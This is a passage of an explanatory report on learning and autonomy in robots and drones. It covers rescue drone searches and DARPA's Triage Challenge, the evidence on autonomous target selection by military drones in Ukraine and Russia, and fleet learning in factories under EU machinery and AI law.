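In July 2025, the Piedmont mountain rescue service used similar methods in a real search for a climber who had disappeared on Monviso, in the Italian Alps, the previous September. Its pilots photographed the most likely gullies with two drones, and software checked about 2,600 images for patches of colour that didn't fit the surroundings. One patch was the climber's red helmet. The rescuers flew back for a closer look and recovered the body.

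The software saved days of looking through photographs of rock, but the search also depended on people who knew the mountain well enough to choose the right gullies. The software didn't need to learn anything during the search.

Other agencies are still deciding what to buy. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (October 2026) reported that the US Department of Homeland Security had brought first responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess a four-legged robot and a set of portable radio networks. Responders can send the robot into a dangerous building and look through its cameras, but they control its movements remotely. Both products were already on the market, so the exercise is a better guide to what agencies might soon adopt than most research prototypes are.

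### The Triage Challenge

DARPA's current rescue competition, the Triage Challenge, tests whether robots can both find and assess casualties. Actors and mannequins play the casualties, so the judges know the correct assessments. This is hard to arrange in a real disaster, which nobody can study like a laboratory experiment (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*).

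*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes field tests with 20 casualties, scored under criteria that rewarded speed. A robot earned four points for correctly reporting on severe bleeding within a "golden window" and two points for a correct report after it. The same applied to breathing difficulties. Rewarding speed makes medical sense because severe bleeding can kill within minutes, but a team that waits for a person to check a report can lose half the points for it.

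Some teams have run robots without any human intervention. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes robots that searched for casualties and assessed them on their own for up to 30 minutes. The paper analyses two scenarios, a battlefield and a convoy ambush, but leaves out a third, an aeroplane crash, in which technical problems limited the data. Its results therefore describe the system when it worked, and a rescue service would also need to know how often it fails.

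Performance also varied greatly between disasters, so a high score in one kind is weak evidence of how a team will do in another. The University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that the 2025 event had two scenarios, a daytime air crash and a night-time attack on a convoy. In DARPA's results, the overall winner, DART, scored 536 points in one scenario and 192 in the other, where three teams beat it. UAS-DTU scored 109 in the scenario where DART scored 536, and 278 in the other.

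The final took place in College Station, Texas, in November 2026. According to DARPA, teams first had to pass separate tests at full autonomy. In one, they had 15 minutes to locate as many casualties as possible and lost points for each false alarm. In another, they had five minutes to assess casualties whose positions they already knew.

The teams that passed then worked alongside human medics, indoors and in smoke and poor light. Half of the score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and assessed casualties. The rest covered treatment by the medics and decisions about evacuation. Teams earned a 15-point bonus if their machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the time, so a team could win the bonus with people driving its robots for the other 40%.

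RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, won the final and $1.5 million. Violante describes the scene as an open-air market that a tornado had just hit, with 54 casualties in collapsed buildings, basements and cars, on the ground, or wandering and asking for help. The team used custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' Spot robots.

This is the best recent evidence that robots can help medics in a large and confusing disaster. It does not show that robots could do the job alone, because the final tested medics and machines together. The scoring also did not measure learning after deployment, so a team with frozen models could earn every point.

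### What a second pass is worth

If a drone flies over a valley and finds nobody, the search team has to decide whether to send another. Search theory, which grew out of the hunt for submarines in the Second World War, gives a simple answer when the passes are independent. If each pass detects a person with probability p, then n passes detect the person with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each pass independently detects 70% of people. The first misses 30%, and the second misses 30% of those, or 9% of the total, so together they find 91%. Eight passes would find more than 99.99%.

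But suppose both drones carry the same learned detector, and it misses people who are half covered in snow because its training images contained none. If the missed 30% are all half covered, the second drone misses the same people as the first, so the total stays at 70% after two passes or eight.

Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. Imagine that 20% of people are in the detector's blind spot, and that each pass finds 87.5% of the others. A single pass still finds 0.8 × 0.875 = 70% of everyone. Two passes find

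0.8 × (1 − 0.125²) ≈ 79%

and no number of passes can find more than 80%. After one flight, this detector looks the same as one whose misses are purely random. The difference appears only when the drone flies again over people whose positions the testers know.

When drones share what they learn, the team can find fewer people even though each drone detects more. Suppose drones 3 and 5 have learned separately, each detects 70% of people, and their misses are independent. Together they find 91%. Drone 3 then learns a better detector and sends it to drone 5. Each now detects 80%, but both miss the same people, so together they also find only 80%.

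The example exaggerates the difference between learning separately and sharing a detector. Drones that learn separately still have some failures in common, because none of them can see a hiker under an overhang. Drones that share a detector may still see different things if they fly at different heights or the light changes. And if drone 5 can't recognise anyone in snow, it should take drone 3's skill. Still, a shared blind spot could easily arise in practice. In the 2023 system by Nath and colleagues, an agent requests a skill from whichever peer has the highest score, so one successful drone's detector could spread through the whole team along with its blind spot.

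A search team can reduce the chance of missing the same person twice by making the second pass different from the first. It can pair a thermal camera with a colour camera, fly from another direction, or keep an older detector on one drone. It should also record which detector version was used on each pass. Testing each drone alone won't reveal a shared blind spot, so testers need to send pairs of drones over the same hidden mannequins and count how many both miss.

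### Who confirms a find, and who ends the search

In the systems described above, a robot's detection is a lead for a person to check. The operator looks at the image and may send the drone back for a closer view, and then a ground team goes to the spot. The software that Hughes and colleagues built helps by attaching a picture of the casualty to each report.

False alarms take time to check. If software had wrongly flagged one in every hundred of the 2,600 photographs from Monviso, the rescuers would have had 26 false leads, each of which could have meant another flight or a dangerous climb. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the detector stricter, but then it will miss more people. These misses are harder for a supervisor to catch than false alarms, because nobody normally looks at the thousands of images in which the software found nothing.

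Those empty images also influence the decision to stop. Suppose the search manager thinks there is a 60% chance that a hiker is in the gorge and a 40% chance that the hiker is somewhere else. Two drones search the gorge and find nobody. If their passes were independent, there was a 9% chance of missing someone there, and the probability that the hiker is in the gorge falls to

(0.6 × 0.09) / (0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4) ≈ 12%

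If both drones had the same blind spot, the chance of missing someone was 30%, and the probability is still

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 31%

A manager who wrongly assumes the passes were independent may send the ground team elsewhere while the hiker is still in the gorge, even if the drones flew perfectly and every report they sent was accurate.

The official in charge, who in much of the United States is the county sheriff, decides when to suspend a search. The official must weigh the probabilities, how long someone could survive in the cold, whether the weather is getting worse and how much danger the rescuers are in. A robot can supply some of this information, but no robot in the competitions or trials had to decide whether a search should end.

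### Flying out of sight

A drone is much more useful in a search if it can fly beyond its operator's view, but aviation law restricts this because the operator can't see approaching aircraft. Current US rules require drones to stay within their operators' sight, with limited exceptions (FLYING, *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*). One pilot also normally needs a waiver to fly several drones at once, so our rescue service would need permission for its swarm even if every drone stayed in sight.

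Rescue agencies can get exceptions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, says in its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) that it has sped up approvals for first responders in emergencies. It has also proposed a rule, Part 108, to replace case-by-case waivers for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. According to NBAA (2025), a business aviation association, the proposal covers public safety flights as well as deliveries, farming and surveying.

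Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA published the proposed rule in August 2025, almost a year late, and had until December 7, 2026 to issue the final version. As of December 3, the rule had been under White House review since July.

Much of the dispute is about which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, although not near airports or in some other busy areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. This matters to rescuers because a search can bring drones, helicopters and private aircraft into the same narrow valley.

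European Union Regulation 2019/947 sorts drone flights by risk. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no prior authorisation, but the drone must generally stay in sight. Flights beyond sight usually fall into the "specific" category, where the operator normally assesses the risks and gets authorisation from the national aviation authority.

However, many rescue flights are outside this system. Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law, exempts search and rescue carried out by or on behalf of a public authority under a member state's control. Each country sets its own rules for these flights, unless it chooses to apply the EU's. A volunteer drone club that joins a search at the authority's request may therefore come under different rules from one that turns up uninvited.

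## How autonomous are military systems, and do any learn in the field?

Military drones often lose their signal to enemy jamming, rather than to terrain as rescue drones do, and in Ukraine this has shifted one decision after another from the pilot to the drone. Most military drones still attack only targets that a person has chosen. A few have apparently chosen their own, and in July 2026 a drone that nobody could steer or recall killed three civilians. There is no public evidence that any weapon in use has changed its own model in the field or learned a skill from another weapon.

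### Which decisions the machine makes

In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. This was Ukraine's first fully unmanned operation, but soldiers steered the machines remotely, so it was not autonomous. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study drawing on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, found that the Ukrainian military often uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. It is clearer to ask, for each decision, whether a person or the machine makes it.

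Navigation is among the easiest tasks to automate. A drone without satellite positioning can find its way by comparing the ground below with stored images, while a person still decides where it should go. Navigation is harder for ground robots because the fighting keeps changing the landscape and they get stuck on debris. According to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), most Ukrainian ground robots still need a person to do some or all of the steering. They carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, and lay and clear mines. Some carry weapons but generally don't decide when to use them.

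In reconnaissance, machines sort through more material than people could. Ukraine's Zvook network detects aircraft and missiles with acoustic sensors spread over about 20,000 square kilometres. CSIS reports that a detection usually reaches the army's shared map within 12 seconds, and that 1.6% are false alarms. Software like this influences what people fire at and how fast, though it doesn't fire weapons itself. American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, the security researcher Jean-Marc Rickli told AFP (*Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, Gulf News, 2026). That rate averages one every 86 seconds around the clock. Unless many people share the work, whoever approves the targets may not have time to examine them.

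Target recognition means working out what an object probably is. CSIS reports that Ukrainian software used to do this from 300 metres and now does it from about 1 kilometre on average in combat. Both armies try to cause recognition errors with camouflage and inflatable tanks. According to CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, trees also cause errors, and the software sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check what it has locked on to.

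Claims about drone swarms go well beyond what has been shown in practice. Since 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted an aircraft that would command up to ten small drones, which could swap tasks and replace lost leaders in flight. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) found no evidence that anyone had fielded such a swarm, and members of the Ukrainian military could not confirm one either. Russia readily uses half-finished systems in combat, so Bondar concludes that this one never got past the concept stage. In early 2025, Ukrainian swarming was still limited to small experiments. A year later, Kostiuk and colleagues still considered small teams of people and machines more practical, because communications were too unreliable for autonomous swarms.

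The other two decisions are how to reach the target in the last seconds and which target to attack. Ukraine and Russia have automated the final approach on a large scale, mainly because of jamming.

### How jamming moved the final approach on board

A pilot controls a drone by radio, and a jammer drowns the pilot's signal in noise. Whether it succeeds depends largely on which of the two reaches the drone more strongly. With a clear line of sight, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so

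jamming strength / control strength = (P_J / P_C) × (d_C / d_J)²

Here P_J and P_C are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and d_J and d_C are their distances from the drone. Suppose both transmit with equal power and are 10 kilometres apart, with the drone flying from the pilot to the jammer. Halfway, the signals are equally strong. When the drone is 9 kilometres from the pilot and 1 kilometre from the jammer, the jamming is 81 times stronger than the pilot's signal. If the jammer is protecting the target, the pilot is most likely to lose control near the target, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

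Drones can avoid jamming without being autonomous if a cable replaces the radio link. In 2024, drones appeared that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and isn't affected by radio noise. The cable is heavy and reduces range, but CEPA found that these simpler drones dominated the battlefield while commanders waited for AI to improve.

Alternatively, the drone can finish the attack by itself. The pilot flies it to the area, picks a target on the screen and lets the software steer for the last few hundred metres. If the link then fails, nobody can call off the attack.

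CSIS reports that drones with autonomous navigation succeed in about 70 to 80% of attacks, compared with 10 to 20% without it. If attempts succeed independently, an army needs on average about 7 drones per success at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. This roughly fits the accounts of CSIS's interviewees, who often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But these figures come from people who build and use the systems, not from a controlled comparison, and Ukrainian forces counted on hitting within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point.

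Automatic final approach has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. According to the newsletter Trench Art, short-range attack drones began getting AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range ones in 2026. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, has basic AI functions. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025.

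The Molniya's software follows a moving patch that stands out from its background. It can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, so the pilot has to do that before locking on.

Manufacturers also have a reason to exaggerate. The maker of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian drone, credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, which would be impressive for automatic guidance. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

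### Machines that choose their own targets

On June 10, 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator Mode" and attacked whatever they found in an area, with no link to an operator and no video sent back. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

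This account depends on Kokhanovskyy alone, and he sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and probably won't, since its policy prohibits using AI in this way. The later inspection could show that people had died, but not how the software had classified them, and in such a heavily contested place something else might have killed them. Still, an outright invention is less likely because Kokhanovskyy was speaking at an event run by Ukraine's embassy and describing something the country's own rules forbid.

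A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. News reports called these attacks the first killings by fully autonomous drones, but the panel did not establish that the drones killed anyone without an operator.

Bondar thinks Russia has probably gone further and used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, repeatedly in combat. When Ukrainian specialists took apart V2Us from June and July 2025, they found mobile-phone modems, through which an operator could have sent commands. Drones from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, but they had a computer that could recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people. These findings are better evidence than a manufacturer's claim. The recognition software suggests that the drones did more than fly to coordinates entered before launch, which would not require it.

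The evidence on how V2Us behave in groups is weaker. Six or seven can fly in formation, apparently without radio, and each has distinctive markings on its wings. Bondar suggests the drones recognise one another's markings by camera, but says this is an inference. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Bondar takes this as a sign that the group made its own decision. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so a person might have redirected the group in May.

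The best-documented case is the strike on Zaporizhzhia. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which came from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
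- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside the drones, of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The minicomputer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the experts could see terrain images that would help it stay on course. They said that its code showed which kinds of target it could recognise and attack.

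According to this account, a person sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to choose an object there, such as a propane tank. The Insider reports that the drone never reached one because it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded close by.

The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call it off. It is harder to tell what the drone selected as its target, because its code can show what it was able to recognise but not what it recognised in its last seconds. It probably did not select the three people who died. It seems to have been looking for a tank and hit the wrong place, as an ordinary missile might. A pilot watching through the camera might have avoided the building or noticed the people.

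The experts who examined the drones were all on one side of the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the computer in each, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. But Bondar had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties in April, so whether the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first depends on the standard of proof.

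Russia and Ukraine are still experimenting with such drones. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine was testing its own in Russian-held Crimea, with no reported deaths. AFP reported in November 2026 that these weapons were not yet in widespread use.

### American programmes

The best-known American swarm programmes have focused on coordinating many machines. In 2016, three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones, which arranged themselves in formation without individual pilots. OFFSET, a DARPA programme that ended in 2021, aimed to let a small infantry unit direct up to 250 air and ground robots. In August 2023, the Pentagon announced its Replicator initiative and promised thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds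 by the deadline.

Members of a swarm may constantly exchange positions and tasks without learning anything. If one Perdix drone dropped out, the others could close the gap by following the same rules as before.

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal described the programme's approach as "compliance by design". Engineers build in legal and operational limits from the start. The software gets more freedom in sensing and coordination, but a person still decides whether to use force.

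It is unclear whether the United States has already gone beyond this in war. AFP mentions analysts who say the country used lethal autonomous weapons in its attacks on Iran. Small Wars Journal describes the AI in that war as helping people find and select targets. The two accounts may define autonomy differently, but neither is good evidence that an American weapon chose a human target by itself.

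An earlier DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, tested software trained by reinforcement learning. In 2023, the software flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights, with safety pilots on board. According to DARPA, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. So the aircraft's behaviour changed a great deal during the programme, but people made the changes and checked them between flights.

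### Frozen, retrained or learning?

According to Bondar, when air defences hit one V2U, the others take evasive action and regroup. Drones can adapt in this way without learning. A drone with a frozen policy π(a|s) will act differently when the state s changes, for instance because a neighbour has disappeared. It has learned only if the policy changes, so that it would respond differently to the same situation next time. Claims that a weapon "adapts" to its surroundings usually leave unclear whether its policy changes.

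Most attack drones would have little chance to learn from one another. A one-way drone destroys itself in its first successful attack, and anything it learned on the way is lost unless the drone transmits it first. The later V2Us and the Zaporizhzhia drones had no radio, which protected them from jamming but left them no way to share anything they learned.

Armies instead retrain their models centrally. For example, when a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to train the model. Engineers then update all the stations remotely. Ukrainian companies that make recognition software favour small models, which they can retrain quickly and run on cheap chips. By June 2026, more than 100 companies could use combat footage from Brave1, a Ukrainian government platform for defence technology, to train AI to detect enemy drones, according to a post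 reproduced by Tom's Hardware.

CSIS also writes that machine learning lets systems learn from each operation, partly through reinforcement learning. It does not say where the training takes place, so this does not show that drones learn at the front. In the same study, CSIS writes that the AI then in use mostly did basic recognition and tracking.

The closest thing to learning in the field is Mushtra-E, a retraining system that Kronshtadt offers for military drones. It automates collecting a unit's own images, checking them, retraining the recognition model and loading the new model. One version of Mushtra-E is for tactical units in the field, so a unit could update its drones without sending images to a distant laboratory. The drones would not retrain themselves, however, and the systems connect in a hierarchy rather than as equals.

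Bondar's account of Mushtra-E draws heavily on the manufacturer's material and does not establish that any unit has used it in combat. Kronshtadt also has a record of promoting swarms that never appeared, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. Mushtra-E is therefore evidence that the Russian industry has thought about retraining near the front, but not that such retraining works there.

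| System | What the machine decides | What is publicly known about its learning |
|---|---|---|
| Zvook | Which sounds are threats | Engineers retrain it centrally and update every station |
| Ukrainian recognition modules | What an object probably is | Companies train them before use and retrain them on new data |
| Lancet | Possibly the final approach | The maker appears to have retrained it on more data |
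| Molniya strike drones | How to follow a target that a pilot has locked | Simple tracking, with no sign of learning in flight |
| V2U | Probably which target to attack | Pretrained, with no evidence of change in flight |
| Ukrainian test drones, 2024 | Reportedly which targets to attack in an area | No details |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Which object to attack at a chosen site | Pretrained, with no report of change in flight |
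| Modified F-16 | How to manoeuvre in a mock dogfight | Engineers changed the software between flights |
| Mushtra-E | Nothing in flight, since it retrains other systems | The maker offers retraining in the field, but combat use is unconfirmed |

An army could be keeping such a capability secret, since the Ukrainian test remained unknown to the public for two years. Wreckage could provide some evidence. If investigators recovered several drones from the same batch after different flights and found identical models on them, the drones had probably not learned in the air. Different models would be harder to interpret, because the manufacturer might have updated some of them before launch.

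### The military case for and against less supervision

Jamming is probably the best military reason for less supervision. If a drone has no control link, an enemy can't cut the link or trace its signal to the operator. Operators are targets too. Bondar describes how Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, attacks the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone teams depend on. However, a pilot can get around jamming by controlling the drone through a cable, or by choosing the target before the software takes over. Jamming justifies letting the machine choose the target only when no link will reach far enough and nobody can identify the target in advance.

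Ukraine also wants to save its soldiers' lives. It has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS found broad agreement among officers that machines should replace people in direct combat. Automation also makes pilots easier to replace, because soldiers can learn to use these drones in 30 minutes to a day. But the attack at Lyptsi kept infantry out of danger with remote control alone, so letting the machines choose their targets would mainly have reduced the number of operators needed.

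The speed argument for autonomy is strongest in defence, when drones or missiles arrive faster than people can respond. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that, for now, needs a human only at the last step. Mistakenly shooting down an uncrewed drone usually does less harm than mistakenly attacking people, although an interceptor could also hit a crewed aircraft.

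In attack, the speed of autonomous systems could make a crisis harder to stop. Small Wars Journal warns of a "flash crash" on the battlefield, in which each side's machines react to the other's before anyone can intervene. The term comes from the stock market, where automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% in May 2010 before they largely recovered, all in roughly half an hour. This is an argument by analogy, but war may well be more dangerous than trading in this respect, because a stock exchange can suspend trading, while no equivalent body can suspend fighting between two hostile armies.

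Supporters of autonomy also expect it to make attacks more precise. The higher success rates in Ukraine are encouraging, but they measure how often drones reach their targets, not whether those targets were correctly identified. If better guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, drones will also hit five times as many wrongly chosen targets, unless someone catches the mistakes first.

The number of mistakes also depends on where the drone is. Suppose its software correctly flags 95% of military trucks but also flags 2% of everything else. At the front, it sees 50 military trucks and 50 other objects. It flags about 48 trucks and one other object, so 98% of its choices are right. Over a town, it sees 5 military trucks and 995 other objects. The same software flags about 5 trucks and 20 other objects, so about 80% of its choices are wrong. A commander who trusts a drone because it did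 well at the front could badly misjudge how it will do in a town.

Unpredictability is another problem. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that machine-learning systems can find and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. The research behind this point is an experiment in which simulated agents invented new hide-and-seek tactics while they were still learning, so it applies most directly to a weapon that keeps learning in use. A model that has stopped learning can't invent tactics this way, but it can still fail in surroundings its designers never tested. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2026 that even the most advanced AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The small models that fit on a cheap drone may be more predictable than a general-purpose AI because their job is much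 narrower, but recognising a target is only part of deciding whether to attack it.

Finally, a commander who sends out a drone without a link cannot call it back if a ceasefire begins, friendly troops advance or civilians arrive after launch. The commander also may not find out what it attacked. In the Ukrainian test, pilots had to send other drones to look at the damage. Small Wars Journal points out that an army will find it hard to review an attack without video or operator logs. The army's engineers also have no footage of the drone's mistakes to use in training the next version.

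## How are learning robots used in industry, and what safety law covers a machine that changes?

A factory robot usually has steady power, a fast network and people close by, unlike a drone in a storm or a war. It can send everything it records to a central computer, and in 2026 trials, fleets of up to 96 robots improved within hours this way. The trials used set tasks rather than ordinary production, so they show what is possible in factories rather than common practice.

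European law requires a manufacturer to show that a machine is safe before selling it. The law also has rules for machines that change later, but it is unclear how they apply to robots that learn from one another.

### How a fleet learns

Fleet learning is central retraining in a fast loop. Engineers train a first model, usually on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. The robots then send recordings of their own attempts to a data centre, where a program keeps retraining the shared model on them and sending it back. The loop can run without anyone inspecting each version of the model.

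*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a training program that uses robots' failures to select which recordings to learn from. For each failed attempt, the program takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end. It then searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches and trains more often on what the robots did there. If one robot fumbles a phone charger, the model learns from robots that held a charger in a similar position and got it into the box. In a test with 16 robots, this method reached a success rate of 86.7%, compared with 64.2% when the program chose successful recordings at random.

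The 96 robots in the largest trial were two-armed machines made by AgiBot, a Chinese company. Packing a phone and its accessories into a box took them two to three minutes. The final success rate of 98.3% comes from 120 attempts by two robots that had contributed no training data, so the skill carried over to other robots of the same model. But two failures in 120 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 94% to 99.5%. Even at a success rate of 98.3%, the 9,834 attempts the fleet made on the day of the trial would produce about 164 failures.

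With only eight robots, the updated model was worse at packing phones than the original, perhaps because the robots had too few successes to learn from. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and the experiment can't separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of more data. A company with eight robots should at least keep the old version in case the new one is worse.

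*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of 16 two-armed robots that shared a single policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. After a few hours of practice, the average success rate was 95%. The policy also learns directly from failures. A second model, the critic, estimates how likely each action is to lead to success, and training shifts the policy towards the actions with higher estimates. Most of the authors work for AgiBot, which has an interest in good results.

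Using one policy for many tasks is efficient, but an update that improves tea-making could also change how the robots handle groceries. Engineers would have to retest all eight tasks after each update.

Training even a few more robots together can raise their success rate. In *SOP* (2026), a single robot reached 80.5% after three hours of training, while four robots training together reached 92.5%.

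### How often people step in

In the phone-packing trial, experts didn't have to demonstrate the right movement, and nobody corrected the robots' movements during the final stage of learning. But people still watched for danger, reset the table after each attempt and marked the attempt as a success or failure. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, so someone had to mark one every 2.5 seconds on average.

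At an earlier stage, people had also corrected the robots by taking over when something went wrong. Adding robots then eventually stopped improving results on phone packing and made them worse on stool assembly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that people may have been unable to monitor and correct so many robots at once, though changes in the data could also explain these results. Wang and colleagues' system still lets people take over during an attempt and adds their corrections to the training data.

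The robots in the 96-robot trial did not wait for one another. The researchers estimated that making every robot finish an attempt before each update would have cut the number of attempts by two thirds. Without waiting, however, neighbouring robots can be running different versions of the policy at the same moment, which makes it harder for a safety inspector to know what to inspect.

### Central or direct sharing?

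A recording of one phone-packing attempt is about 1.58 gigabytes. At 24 attempts a minute, the fleet produced about 5 gigabits of data per second, which its dedicated 30-gigabit link could easily carry. Rescue drones could not send nearly that much data by radio, so they have a much stronger reason to exchange small skills directly.

Some researchers want direct sharing in factories too. The University of Agder's *Collective efficient deep learning and networked control for multiple collaborative robot systems* (2024) describes DEEPCOBOT, a project that aims to let robots that work beside people share experience and computing power with neighbouring robots over a wireless network. The university hopes this will speed up learning and make the robots more robust, but it has not yet reported results there.

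In a factory, as in the valley, direct sharing would allow local policies and remove the need for a server. But every robot may then end up with a different policy that needs its own tests, and engineers would have no single place to hold back a new version or restore the old one.

Soltoggio and colleagues point out that engineers normally test a model after training and before use, but they have to test a lifelong learner while it is in use, including checking whether it has forgotten any skills. Safety law is mostly based on the older approach of testing before use.

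### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's main law on robot safety is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It excludes machinery specially designed for military or police use.

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to meet a list of safety requirements, and attach the CE mark, which declares that it complies. Manufacturers can usually carry out this conformity assessment themselves, but for six categories of product they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to check products.

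Two of the six categories cover safety components and built-in systems that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A safety function is one whose failure could increase a risk, such as stopping an arm when a person comes close. A robot that learns to recognise people so that it can stop in time therefore needs a notified body, but a robot does not need one just because it learns a better way to pack phones.

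The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, asks whether the term covers only machines that keep learning after sale, or also frozen models. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning, because a frozen model does not evolve. The broad reading arguably fits the purpose of the list better, because one reason for listing a product is uncertainty about how to assess its risks, and a frozen neural network can be hard to assess too. Robots that learn from their peers count as self-evolving on either reading, so the question matters more to makers of frozen models.

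For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer must, among other things:

- assess the foreseeable hazards of the way it intends the machine to evolve
- keep the machine within its defined task and movement space
- prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning
- make it possible to correct the machine at all times
- enable the machine to record its safety-related decisions, and keep these records for a year.

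Manufacturers must also ensure that a log of safety software versions installed after sale is available for five years. If an arm received new safety software from a peer every hour, its log would grow to about 43,800 entries over those five years.

These rules allow a machine to learn but limit how its behavior may change. The ban on hazardous changes could be very strict, since almost any change in how a heavy arm moves could be dangerous in some situation. The ban is more workable if it covers only changes that the machine's other protections would not make safe.

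### When a change needs a new assessment

Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change after sale is a "substantial modification" only if it meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

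A business that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine and must carry out a new conformity assessment.

The definition works well when a factory bolts a larger motor onto a press, but it is harder to apply to a robot that changes a little every hour. Each update might be too small to require a new guard, while a hundred together might require one. The definition does not specify whether to judge the updates individually or together.

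A planned European Commission guide may help. Work on its treatment of substantial modification and safety functions was still under way in April 2026, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report by CECE, the European construction equipment industry's association. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, reported that the Commission planned to publish the guide in the last quarter of the year.

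### What happened to the AI Act's rules for robots

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with learning after sale more directly. Three of its articles on high-risk systems are especially relevant:

- **Article 14** requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), override the system and stop it safely.
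- **Article 15** requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later operations. For example, a detector might miss workers in dark overalls, label those images "no person" and then train on them, which would make the next version even more likely to miss such workers.
- **Article 43** requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But it exempts changes to a learning system that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

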